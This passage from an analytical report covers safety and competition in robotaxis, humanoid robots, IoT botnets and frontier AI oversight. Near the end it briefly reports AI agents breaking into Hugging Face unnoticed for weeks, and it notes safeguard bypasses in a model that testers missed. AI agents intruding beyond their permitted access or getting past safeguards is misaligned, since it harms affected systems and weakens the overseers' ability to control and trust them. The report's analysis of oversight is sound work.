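But Uber had designed the system so that this one person was the last protection. Its software didn't account for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk, although operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. The software also held back emergency braking if braking could only soften a crash, not prevent it. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic brakes whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar interfered with each other. After the crash, its engineers fixed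 the interference by changing a radar frequency.

The decision that bears most on whether Uber was rushing came in the autumn of 2017, when it removed a layer of protection to put more test cars on the road. Until then, each car had carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record what the system did. Uber gave both jobs to one person, helped by a new tablet, and told investigators that this allowed it to increase the number of test cars. The NTSB didn't investigate whether Uber did this to catch up with Waymo, but the reasoning is the same as in the data race, where more machines mean faster learning.

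Managers seldom checked the videos, but between April 2017 and February 2018 they still caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones. Uber's self-driving unit had over 1,000 employees but no safety division or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said Uber "did not make safety the top priority", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019).

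The NTSB also listed Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. The state had no process for reviewing a company's safety plan before testing began, and it still had none when the NTSB finished its report.

Uber stopped testing its self-driving cars the day after one killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. When it resumed nine months later, it put two operators in each car, kept Volvo's automatic emergency braking switched on, and drove at no more than 25 mph around a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. Prosecutors charged the operator in the Tempe crash, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but didn't charge Uber.

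### Cruise and the missing sentence

In 2023, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was competing with Waymo for passengers in San Francisco. On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran her over and stopped. The car's sensors failed to detect that she was underneath, and the car dragged her more than 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

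The human driver caused the first impact, and Cruise might have recovered from the crash, but its problems grew because it left the dragging out of its account. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise employees described the crash the next morning to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle regulator. They didn't mention the dragging, and the part of the video showing it didn't play. Cruise sent NHTSA the video that day but omitted the dragging from its written report, and didn't correct the omission in another report ten days after the crash.

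California's Department of Motor Vehicles withdrew Cruise's licence to run driverless cars. Cruise suspended driverless service nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update, Newsday reports. It later paid a $1.5 million penalty under a consent order with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The order also covered incomplete reports of other crashes. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and report annually to prosecutors, who could revive the charge within three years.

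Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. That suggests Cruise saw oversight as an obstacle, though an arrogant company without competitors could have acted the same way. GM closed the robotaxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it. The two penalties totalled $2 million, about 0.02% of that sum. Losing the licence hurt Cruise far more, because it couldn't carry passengers or rebuild trust while its cars were parked.

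### How safe are Waymo's cars?

Waymo publishes its crash record for five metropolitan areas and compares it with the rate for human drivers there. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271 million miles in those areas with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports how many fewer crashes its cars had than human drivers would have had over the same distance, as both a percentage and a number, so we can calculate the approximate totals. The figure for all injuries comes from a separate Waymo statement.

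| Crashes over 271 million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 78 | 435 | 82% |
| Any injury | 185 | 1,026 | 82% |

These differences are large, and they include every crash regardless of fault. According to Quartz (2026), Waymo has published some of its research with the insurer Swiss Re, the research has passed peer review, and federal authorities receive the crash reports. So Waymo can't easily hide bad crashes, though it still chooses the comparison method.

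The estimate for serious injuries is based on about three crashes. With so few, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, assuming the human benchmark is exact. Deaths are even rarer. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so 271 million miles at that rate would bring about three deaths, too few for a reliable comparison.

The benchmark includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and old cars without automatic brakes, so it is easier to beat than a sober person in a new car would be. Quartz notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

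Empty cars also improve the injury figures. Hubbard finds that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, whereas a human-driven car always carries at least one person who could get hurt. But this can't explain most of the difference, because airbag deployments depend much less on how many people are on board, and they fell by 82% too.

A more serious limit is that the data come from the cities where Waymo has operated longest. By October it was in 15 metropolitan areas. Its reports covered just over 220 million miles by the end of March and 270 million by the end of June, or about 50 million miles in a quarter. If each car kept driving the same distance, a fleet five times as large would drive about 250 million miles a quarter, nearly as much as the whole published record. At the current rate of serious crashes, that fleet would have about 11 a year. If the rate rose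 in unfamiliar cities, people would get hurt before the increase showed up in the statistics.

### Closed lanes and school buses

Crash rates also miss dangerous driving that happens not to hurt anyone. In November 2026 California's DMV called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department cited three cars that had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame and another that had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was deliberately slowing traffic.

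Waymo issued two recalls within days (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). One was for driving into closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to obey people directing traffic. The recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo's filing lists 11 entries into closed lanes (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). Waymo said the lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries, and it is keeping its cars off freeways until it has a final fix.

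After its cars drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin, Waymo updated their software in November 2025 and filed a recall the next month. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the update (The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*). More cars were on the road by then, so the rate of incidents per mile may have fallen, but the update clearly didn't solve the problem.

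Waymo's 271 million fairly safe miles can't rule out rare disasters, such as a car hitting a child who steps out from behind a bus. Its cars all run much the same software, so a fault in one is probably in thousands. By contrast, when one human driver ignores a bus's stop sign, other drivers don't become more likely to do it.

Waymo was still expanding quickly during these months. In late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five cities within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). No public evidence connects the expansion to the faults on freeways or near school buses. But a cautious company might have confirmed that its school-bus fix worked before planning for five times as many cars.

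### Tesla's figures

In November 2025, Tesla said that North American drivers using its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software travelled about 5 million miles between major collisions, against about 700,000 for the average American driver. But a person must sit behind the wheel and take over when the software makes a mistake, so the figure measures the safety of the driver and software together, not of the software alone. The comparison may also overstate the software's benefit, because Tesla's cars are newer than average and their owners may switch the software off in difficult conditions.

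Tesla's robotaxis would be a fairer comparison with Waymo, but in October 2025 Tesla said those in Austin had driven only about a quarter of a million miles. At the human rate in Waymo's data, human drivers would have about 0.05 serious-injury crashes over that distance. A fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash before we could be 95% confident that it was safer than human drivers. In 2025 Tesla also asked NHTSA to withhold the company's descriptions of robotaxi crashes as confidential business information. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether a robotaxi drove into something or another driver hit it while it was parked.

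### The lawsuit at Figure

No maker of humanoid robots publishes safety data comparable to Waymo's crash data. The most detailed claims about safety at one of these companies come from a wrongful dismissal lawsuit that Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, filed against the company in November 2025.

Gruendel warned executives that Figure's robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull", according to *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (Newsio, 2025), a copy of a CNBC report. The complaint describes a malfunctioning robot that cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. It also alleges that Figure gutted a safety plan after a funding round and fired Gruendel in September 2025, days after his most serious warning. The round valued Figure at $39 billion, about 15 times its value in early 2024, according to *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025).

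In the complaint, Gruendel blames competition fairly directly, claiming that executives rejected proposals to reduce risk because they wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly (Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025)).

Figure denies the claims and said it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. It can also point to Gruendel's earlier praise of its safety work, which *'Skull-Cracking Force'* describes. That praise is weak evidence for either side, because Gruendel alleges that the company later cut back its safety plans.

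No verdict or settlement appears in coverage of the case, so these are still one side's allegations. Even a verdict might not establish whether the robots were dangerous. One of the California laws behind the suit protects employees who disclose what they reasonably believe to be a violation, according to the law firm DDG. Gruendel could win even if his belief was wrong, as long as it was reasonable, or he could lose because Figure proved that it had another reason for dismissing him.

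### Robots that fall over

Engineers can make a conventional robot arm safe with a fence and a button that cuts its power. The arm is bolted to the floor, so it stops when the power goes off. A humanoid has to keep moving its legs to stay upright, so it falls if somebody cuts the power. If a rigid body 1.7 metres tall topples from standing, its top hits the floor at about 7 metres a second (25 km/h). People beside a humanoid could be safer if it stayed switched on long enough to kneel.

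The existing international standards were written largely for stable machines. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and ISO 13482 covers robots that help people in daily life. In 2025 a committee at the International Organization for Standardization was still drafting ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. A standard like this has to define what counts as a safe stop, how far people should stay from a robot that might fall, and how makers should test such robots.

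For now, companies can keep people away from their robots, as Tesla does by confining its own to supervised areas. That works in a factory but not in a home, where there might be children, pets or stairs. A hacker who took control of a connected robot could also make it dangerous, even if it had passed every mechanical test.

Without a common standard, a careful maker also has trouble proving that its robots are safer than its rivals'. A buyer can compare two robots' prices and watch videos of them folding shirts, but can't see how much force each applies when a sensor fails. A maker that spends six months reducing that force loses six months of sales and may get little credit for the work. AI developers' customers likewise rewarded only the precautions they could see.

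### Did caution pay?

Waymo's slow approach to developing robotaxis appears to have worked better than the faster approach of Uber and Cruise. Waymo drove on public roads for over a decade before it carried many passengers, and for years it seemed to be wasting an early lead. Uber and Cruise have since stopped developing robotaxis, and Uber now offers Waymo's cars through its app in some cities.

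Waymo could move slowly because Alphabet funded it. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen funded, never had a scandal like Uber's or Cruise's, but its backers closed it in 2022 because they didn't expect profits soon enough. Caution probably helps a company with enough money to wait, but one running out of cash has a reason to hurry.

Tesla has sold driver-assistance software for years while promising that full autonomy was close. It could earn money from an unfinished product because the driver remained responsible for it. Makers of humanoid robots can't do this as easily, because a robot that needs constant supervision saves its owner very little work.

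### What makes hurrying expensive

As with xAI's gas turbines, an order to stop operating would cost a rich company far more than a fine. If an average ride costs $20, Waymo's 51,000 daily rides in California bring in about $1 million a day. Two days without its California licence would cost Waymo about as much as Cruise paid in penalties. A ban also starts within days, before a company has had time to profit from the risk it took.

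Recalls are a weaker deterrent than they used to be. When a car maker had to replace a part in a million cars, a recall could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Waymo can send a software update to its whole fleet. This improves safety by delivering repairs quickly, but it also makes releasing software early and correcting it later cheaper. The November recall is more expensive because Waymo has taken its cars off freeways while it works on the fix.

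Courts can impose larger costs, but slowly. In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, more than 100 times Cruise's penalties, over a fatal 2019 crash involving its driver-assistance system, Autopilot. A start-up with a year's cash left may not worry much about a verdict six years away. When nobody is driving, though, victims have an obvious company to sue, so a robotaxi operator should have a stronger reason to be careful than a company that can blame the driver.

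Crashes also affect rivals. Toyota and Nvidia paused their road tests after Uber's crash. A reckless company's accidents can therefore set back careful companies, which is another form of the hazard externality in the economic models. Careful companies may also gain, as Waymo did when Cruise's passengers needed another robotaxi service.

These incentives work for cars because crashes happen on public streets and companies must report them. If a humanoid damages a refrigerator in a private building, the incident can stay secret. American employers must report deaths and the most serious injuries at work to the government, but not near misses. Until large numbers of humanoids work among the public, their makers will feel much more pressure from investors who want robots soon than from people the robots might hurt.

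## The race in connected devices, and its security record

Speakers, cameras, glasses and routers seldom injure anyone, but criminals can hijack millions of them and use them to attack other people. They also vastly outnumber robots. The research firm IoT Analytics counted 18.5 billion connected devices in 2024, excluding phones, tablets and computers, and expects 39 billion in 2030, according to IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025). *Enterprise IoT hits USD $324bn as AI drives autonomy* (Salivio, 2026) gives the firm's total for the end of 2025 as 21.1 billion, with 45% in businesses. That leaves about 11.6 billion for consumers, more than one per person worldwide.

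### What a company gains from a device

Whoever makes a device usually chooses its default voice assistant, and most people never change it. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, according to documents from the US government's antitrust case against Google. Being the default assistant could be worth even more, because an assistant often gives one answer instead of a page of ten results.

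A device also collects data that a website can't. A camera in glasses records roughly what the wearer is looking at. A car's software logs where people drive, and they may spend an hour a day in front of the car's screen. In 2023 General Motors said it would drop Apple's CarPlay from its new electric cars and use a system built with Google, which gave GM more control over the data and any subscriptions it might sell.

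Devices can take over some of the computing from data centres. Suppose a company's 100 million speakers each send 20 requests a day to a data centre, and each request costs a tenth of a cent to process. The company spends $2 million a day, or $730 million a year. If chips inside the speakers can handle half of the requests, the company saves $365 million a year, and its customers pay for the chips and the electricity.

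Processing requests on the device is better for privacy, but the strongest models are too large to run on a smart speaker. Companies competing to offer the best assistant may therefore send more data to their own servers. In March 2025 Amazon withdrew a setting that had let some Echo owners keep their voice recordings off its servers, explaining that its new AI features relied on the cloud.

### Selling hardware at cost

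Jeff Bezos said in 2012 that Amazon sold its Kindle readers and tablets at roughly what they cost to make, and wanted to earn money when people used them. Xiaomi promised in 2018 that its net profit margin on hardware would never exceed 5%.

Selling devices at a loss only works if enough buyers later pay for something else. If a speaker costs $60 to make and sells for $40, and a subscription earns $4 a month after running costs, a subscriber makes up the $20 loss in five months. If only one buyer in ten subscribes, recovering the loss on all ten speakers takes more than four years. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Amazon's devices business had lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021.

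Companies accept such losses because established customers seldom leave. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) cites a standard result that a company's customer base should be worth the total cost of switching all those customers to a competitor, where the customers bear that cost. If changing assistants would cost a household $150 in new devices and time, 10 million such households are worth $1.5 billion. The company could lose up to $150 on each household and still at least break even.

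Another reason Meta makes glasses is to have a device of its own, since its apps run on phones that Apple and Google control. In 2022, Meta said a change to Apple's privacy rules would cost it about $10 billion that year. The division that makes its glasses and virtual-reality headsets lost about $19 billion in 2025.

### Where the companies stand

| Company | Position |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Had sold 600 million Alexa devices by February 2025; its newer assistant, Alexa+, costs $19.99 a month or comes free with Prime |
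| Google | Began replacing its old assistant with Gemini on home speakers in October 2025; extra features cost from $10 a month |
| Apple | More than 2.5 billion devices in use (January 2026) |
| Meta | Its partner EssilorLuxottica sold more than 7 million smart glasses in 2025 |
| Samsung | Planned to have Gemini features on 800 million mobile devices by the end of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier |
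| Xiaomi | More than a billion connected devices on its platform, not counting phones, tablets and laptops (September 2025) |
| OpenAI | No device on sale yet |

The companies and their partners supplied these figures, which count different things and so can't be used as a ranking. Google has a stronger position than its own hardware alone would give it, because Samsung and Apple both rely on Gemini.

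OpenAI reaches most of its users through other companies' phones and computers. In 2025 it announced that it was buying io, a hardware start-up led by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, for $6.5 billion. The first product will be a screen-free speaker with a camera, a battery and parts that move on their own, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (Constantin, 2026). MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) reports that OpenAI has designed the speaker to learn about its user and their surroundings, and that the company is also developing a lamp and considering glasses.

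TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026) reports a price above $300, so OpenAI doesn't seem to be copying Amazon's cheap speakers. The device may go on sale in 2027, though OpenAI is in a legal dispute with Apple (Free Press Journal, *What Is OpenAI's First-Ever Hardware Device?*). These details come from press reports about an unreleased product and could change.

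### Why insecure products sell

Anderson argued in 2001 that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad engineering does. One such incentive is to release a product early. A home assistant becomes more useful as more lamps and locks work with it, and their makers give priority to the assistant with the most customers. Software is also expensive to write but almost free to copy, and switching is inconvenient for customers. All three effects favour a few dominant companies, so a company that spends an extra year on security may lose the market to a competitor. Anderson calls it perfectly rational in many such markets to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

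Security checks can deter the partners a new platform needs by making their work harder. Anderson and Moore (2006) write in *The Economics of Information Security* that companies usually neglect security while they build their market position, then add too much of it once they dominate the market, to lock customers in. Some laser printer makers, for example, built in checks that lowered the print quality when they detected a rival's toner cartridge.

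Repairing a product later works less well for security flaws than for other faults, because an attacker needs only one flaw. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours will find about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, or 1% of the total, and will probably miss the attacker's. (Anderson gives this figure as 10%, but that would take 100 million hours.) Most bugs aren't dangerous and one repair can remove many of them, so the defender's real odds are better.

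Buyers can't judge how secure a device is. Suppose a buyer would pay $80 for a secure camera and $40 for an insecure one. If half the cameras on sale are secure and buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most $60. A maker whose secure camera costs $65 to produce then loses money and stops making it, and buyers come to expect insecure cameras and offer only $40. The economist George Akerlof described this process in the market for used cars, and Anderson and Moore apply it to software. They add that the seller often doesn't know how secure a product is.

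Even well-informed buyers would demand too little security, because much of the harm from insecure devices falls on strangers. This is a small-scale example of the hazard externality in the economic models. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might spend $100 on software to protect their own computers but hardly $1 to stop them being used to attack Amazon or Microsoft. If securing a camera costs $2, and an insecure one can be expected to cost its owner 50 cents and everybody else $5, then securing it prevents $5.50 of harm, but its owner would pay only 50 cents for the improvement.

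Only the first of these mechanisms depends on a race for dominance. The others work just as well in a market where many manufacturers compete on price. A maker of basic cameras has little to gain from network effects, because buyers don't care how many of their neighbours own the same model. Matter, a shared standard that Amazon, Apple, Google and Samsung have supported since 2022, makes it easier to use one company's devices with another's assistant, which should weaken the first mechanism over time.

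### Mirai

A botnet is a network of hijacked machines that criminals control remotely. They often use it for denial-of-service attacks, in which the machines send a website so much traffic that real visitors can't get through.

Mirai, which appeared in August 2016, was the first botnet of connected devices to cause widespread alarm. Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) tracked it for seven months in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*. It infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, then settled at 200,000 to 300,000 before peaking at 600,000 in November. Its operators launched more than 15,000 attacks. One hit Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach for much of a day.

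Mirai's success didn't require much skill, because manufacturers had shipped whole product lines with the same few passwords. Many owners never changed them, and on some models they couldn't easily do so. The attacks mostly hurt the customers of companies like Dyn, while the cameras kept working.

Infections had fallen to about 100,000 by February 2017. Three telecom companies in Colombia, Vietnam and Brazil accounted for much of the decline, as infections on their networks fell by 80% to 98%. Antonakakis and colleagues think the companies may have acted against the infected devices. If they did, that supports Varian's proposal, which Anderson describes, to charge the operators of networks that attacks come from. These operators can see the traffic and put pressure on their customers, and there are far fewer of them than camera owners.

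### The botnets of 2025 and 2026

| Botnet | Reported size | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Mirai | 600,000 devices at its peak | November 2016 |
| Aisuru | 500,000 to 4 million | Autumn 2025 |
| KimWolf | More than 2 million | Early 2026 |
| Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad combined | More than 3 million | March 2026 |
| BadBox 2.0 | More than 10 million | July 2025 |
| Unnamed botnet tracked by Qrator Labs | 13.5 million | January–March 2026 |

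These botnet sizes are rough estimates. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* (2025) puts Aisuru at about 500,000 machines, while the company's report on the third quarter of that year (Cloudflare, 2025) estimates one to four million. The figure for KimWolf, a variant of Aisuru, comes from the network operator Arelion, as reported by SecurityBrief Asia.

The largest reported botnet size is probably too high. Qrator Labs, which sells protection against distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, found no botnet bigger than 227,000 devices in 2024, according to its *Q2 2025 DDoS, bots and BGP incidents statistics and overview* (2025). It then watched one grow from 1.33 million to 13.5 million devices in a year, according to its *Q1 2026 DDoS, bad bots, and BGP incidents statistics and overview* (2026). But an earlier announcement, Qrator Labs (2025), shows that the company counts each internet address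 it blocks as a device. One device can use many addresses, because internet providers reassign them. Antonakakis and colleagues saw 55.4 million addresses connected with the Mirai botnet over seven months, although it never had more than about 600,000 devices at a time. A count taken during a single attack is probably inflated too, but it should be much less so.

In 2016, Mirai's attack on security journalist Brian Krebs's website exceeded 600 gigabits per second, among the largest on record at the time. Attacks from the newer botnets reached about 30 terabits per second, around 50 times as much, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). If three million devices took part equally, each would send only about 10 megabits per second. A household with a fast connection might never notice, which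 is a large part of why owners don't demand better protection.

In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities jointly seized internet domains and servers used by the operators of the botnets Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad. In May, KrebsOnSecurity, which Mirai had attacked a decade earlier, reported the arrest of a 23-year-old man in Ottawa on suspicion of building and running KimWolf.

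It is unclear how much the operation achieved. The largest botnet Qrator observed shrank to 2.09 million devices in the second quarter, and Qrator Labs' *Q2 2026 DDoS, bad bots, and BGP incidents* (2026) names the police action as one possible reason. Cloudflare (2026) also links the operation to a drop in attacks above one terabit per second, from 805 in the second quarter to 251 in the third. But the operation took place in March, so it doesn't explain why there were still 805 such attacks in the next three months. New variants are already circulating, and Qrator expects the big botnets to grow back because the supply of vulnerable devices keeps rising and AI tools help criminals find them.

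### Who made the hijacked devices

Well-known manufacturers made a large share of the devices that Mirai infected. Among the infected devices that Antonakakis and colleagues could identify, the most common makers included Dahua, Huawei, ZTE and Cisco. The researchers concluded that some of the world's top consumer electronics companies lacked adequate security practices. However, they could identify a device's type or maker in only 31.5% of the records they collected. Devices from well-known companies are easier to recognise, so unbranded products may have made up a larger share than it seems.

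Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) says criminals had installed malicious software in advance on the devices in the botnet. The devices were mostly cheap streaming boxes, tablets and projectors from little-known Chinese makers, according to Android Authority. Criminals used them for advertising fraud and to hide behind the owners' internet connections. The devices ran the open-source version of Android, which any manufacturer can use for free, and lacked Google's certification and security features. Google has an interest in blaming uncertified products, since it controls the certification, but its account is plausible because a company that depends on its brand has much more to lose by selling infected devices.

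Old products from established brands also add to the security problem. In May 2026, Hackread reported a warning from the security firm VulnCheck that criminals were using a flaw from 2018 to hijack ASUS routers, more than a million by its account. A router can work for ten years, but the manufacturer earns nothing from it after the sale unless it also sells a subscription.

None of the seven companies in the earlier table made a notable share of the devices identified in these botnets. They can update their products remotely, and they have better reasons to protect them, because they want to sell services to the same customers for years and a scandal would affect everything else they sell. Their failures have more often concerned owners' privacy. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Ring, Amazon's camera company, of letting employees watch customers' private videos and of being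 slow to adopt basic protections, which allowed hackers into the accounts of about 55,000 American customers. Ring paid $5.8 million to settle.

The record supports the explanation from the economics of information security better than the idea that a race between large companies makes devices insecure. The botnets grew mainly because devices were cheap, buyers knew little about their security, and the harm fell on strangers. Competition among the large companies probably adds to the danger in another way, by putting more cameras and microphones into homes and connecting them to assistants that can act on what they record. Flaws in those systems would be rarer than flaws in a $30 streaming box but would do more harm to the household.

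### The flaws in Unitree's robots

Robots have the same security weaknesses as cheap cameras, but they can also move. Unitree, the Chinese maker of low-priced humanoids, had security problems in 2025. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of the field, cites two entries about its products in the US government's database of software flaws. One describes an undocumented back door in the Go1 robot dog that let Unitree, or anyone else with the right key, control the robot remotely. The other describes a flaw in later models that let someone within Bluetooth range take control.

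IEEE Spectrum reported in September 2025 that a flaw in Unitree's robots could let one infected robot infect others nearby, and that researchers had published the flaw after Unitree stopped answering them. Unitree said a few days later that it had finished most of the repairs.

Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) found in *Cybersecurity AI* that Unitree's G1 humanoid also sent data from its sensors and internal systems to two remote servers every 300 seconds without telling its operator. They consider this a violation of European privacy law. Many connected products send status reports to their makers, so the main objection is that nobody told the owners. The researchers also showed that an AI agent running on the robot could begin preparing attacks on other computers. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), a related study based on a teardown of a G1 and an examination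 of its software, reports both sophisticated protections and critical weaknesses.

Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which sells security for robots and developed the AI agent used in the demonstration, so the company gains from alarming results. But the paper also calls the security architecture of Unitree's G1 "the most mature we have observed in commercial robotics", which is worrying because it implies that other makers' security is less mature.

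These studies describe the flaws but not the decisions that led to them, so they can't show that Unitree was rushing. Its robots also number in the thousands, too few for a large botnet. Still, a buyer comparing humanoids by price and dancing ability would have had no way to notice the back door.

### Have laws changed the incentive?

| | UK product security law | EU Cyber Resilience Act | US Cyber Trust Mark |
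|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since April 2024 | Reporting duties since September 2026; full rules from December 2027 | Administrator chosen in April 2026; details still unfinished then |
| Compulsory? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Security updates | Makers must say how long they will provide them | Normally for at least five years | Makers state the support period |
| Largest fine | £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide revenue | None for staying out |

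In both compulsory laws, the higher of the two amounts applies.

The American label addresses only buyers' lack of information about security. The White House launched it in January 2025 to identify connected products that meet a security standard, much as Energy Star identifies efficient appliances (White House, 2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) paused the programme that June because UL Solutions, the testing company due to run it, had a joint venture with a Chinese firm and test sites in China, according to Neenan (2026). UL Solutions withdrew in December. In April 2026 the FCC replaced it with an industry group, the ioXt Alliance, and said it looked forward to working out how to implement the scheme (FCC, 2026).

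A working label would let the maker of the $65 camera prove the camera's worth and charge for it. It would do little to reduce harm to strangers, because even fully informed buyers won't pay $2 to protect someone else. Anderson also warned that manufacturers who pay for their own evaluations look for the most lenient evaluator.

Britain's law bans universal default passwords, which allowed Mirai to spread, and requires manufacturers to publish a way to report security flaws. But a company can comply by announcing a very short period of updates, and a password rule does not address malicious software installed on a streaming box before it leaves the factory.

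The Cyber Resilience Act goes much further. It covers almost every product with software and a network connection, including robots, though cars have their own rules. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and any flaw that attackers are already using (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*). They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours, even for products they sold before the law took effect. The EU's cybersecurity agency runs the reporting website, which opened on September 11, according to *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026). Until then, companies had mostly shared such information voluntarily, according to *Get Ready*, a law firm's guide for manufacturers (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026).

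Some evidence suggests that reporting could help. Anderson and Moore describe research by Ashish Arora and colleagues, who found that software companies fixed flaws faster after public disclosure. Attacks also increased, but the number of reported flaws fell over time. The European reports go to the authorities first, and manufacturers must also inform affected users. The wider public may hear nothing, so the pressure on a company's reputation could be weaker than in Arora's study. The reporting duty is three months old, too recent for anyone to have measured its effect.

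The larger change in incentives should come in December 2027, when manufacturers will have to design their products securely and support them before they can sell them in the EU. For a company with revenue of €400 billion, the maximum fine would be €10 billion, far more than Ring's settlement. The fine matters because companies tend to take more care when they have to pay for security failures themselves. Anderson and Moore note that British banks once spent more on security than American banks but still suffered more fraud, because they could usually leave customers with the loss and grew careless.

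Fines of this kind work best on companies that were already fairly careful. The maker of an unbranded streaming box may have no office in Europe and no reputation to protect, and it can reopen under another name. The act also puts duties on importers and shops, but when a customer orders a box directly from a foreign seller, the authorities may struggle to find anybody to fine.

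## Whether public oversight can keep up

Regulators can identify frontier AI developers more easily than the makers of unbranded streaming boxes, whom they may never find. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and their data centres are visible in satellite images. But regulators have little time to act, because a developer can replace a model before outsiders have finished examining it.

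### Five steps from a new model to an enforced decision

To oversee a frontier model, an outside body has to learn that it exists, get access to it, test it, decide what should happen and enforce that decision.

| Step | Time | What speeds it up | What delays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn that the model exists | Two weeks under the EU's notification rule; about three months under California's rule on internal use | A duty to notify during training | Secrecy, or a company's ignorance of what its own models are doing |
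| Get access | Days if the developer volunteers | Standing agreements | Security reviews and disputes over which government goes first |
| Test | From under a week to six months | Automated tests | New dangers, which need new tests |
| Decide | Days, in the US action against Claude Fable 5 | Clear limits that exist before testing starts | Disagreement about how much risk is acceptable |
| Enforce | Days if the company complies; more than a year if it goes to court | A power to take the product off the market | Appeals and untested laws |

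The range for testing comes from OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4, and the court time from the dispute over xAI's turbines.

Suppose an efficient regulator needs ten weeks to act on a new model: two to learn of it, one to get access, four to test it, two to decide and one to enforce the decision. If the developer releases a successor after three months, the decision matters for about three weeks. If a court challenge delayed the decision by a year, it would apply to a model that hardly anyone still used.

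A regulator also can't learn of an incident before the company does. OpenAI's security monitoring took nearly eight weeks to raise an alarm about the agents that broke into Hugging Face. California gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it, but most of the legal definition covers only events that kill or injure people. The break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI might have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

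Testing before release can miss problems too. Digital Watch's *Anthropic forced to disable Fable 5 after US directive* reports Anthropic's account that the US government, the British institute and other outsiders tested Fable 5 before its launch, and that none found a general way around its safeguards. Within days, the US government apparently believed it knew of one. Testers can prove a model is dangerous by finding one serious flaw, but they can't try everything that millions of customers will.

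Even if a test clearly shows that a model can complete 40% of the steps in a serious cyberattack, an official still has to judge whether 40% is too much. That judgment might take months, but an official could answer in a day if the law already set a limit.

### A law's timetable beside a model's

The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious AI law so far, and it took years to arrive.

| Date | EU AI Act | OpenAI's main model at the time |
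|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | European Commission proposes the law | GPT-3 |
| December 2023 | Parliament and governments agree on the text | GPT-4 |
| August 2024 | The law enters into force | GPT-4o |
| August 2025 | First duties for developers of general-purpose models | GPT-5 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can fine those developers | GPT-5.6 |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems, 16 months late | – |

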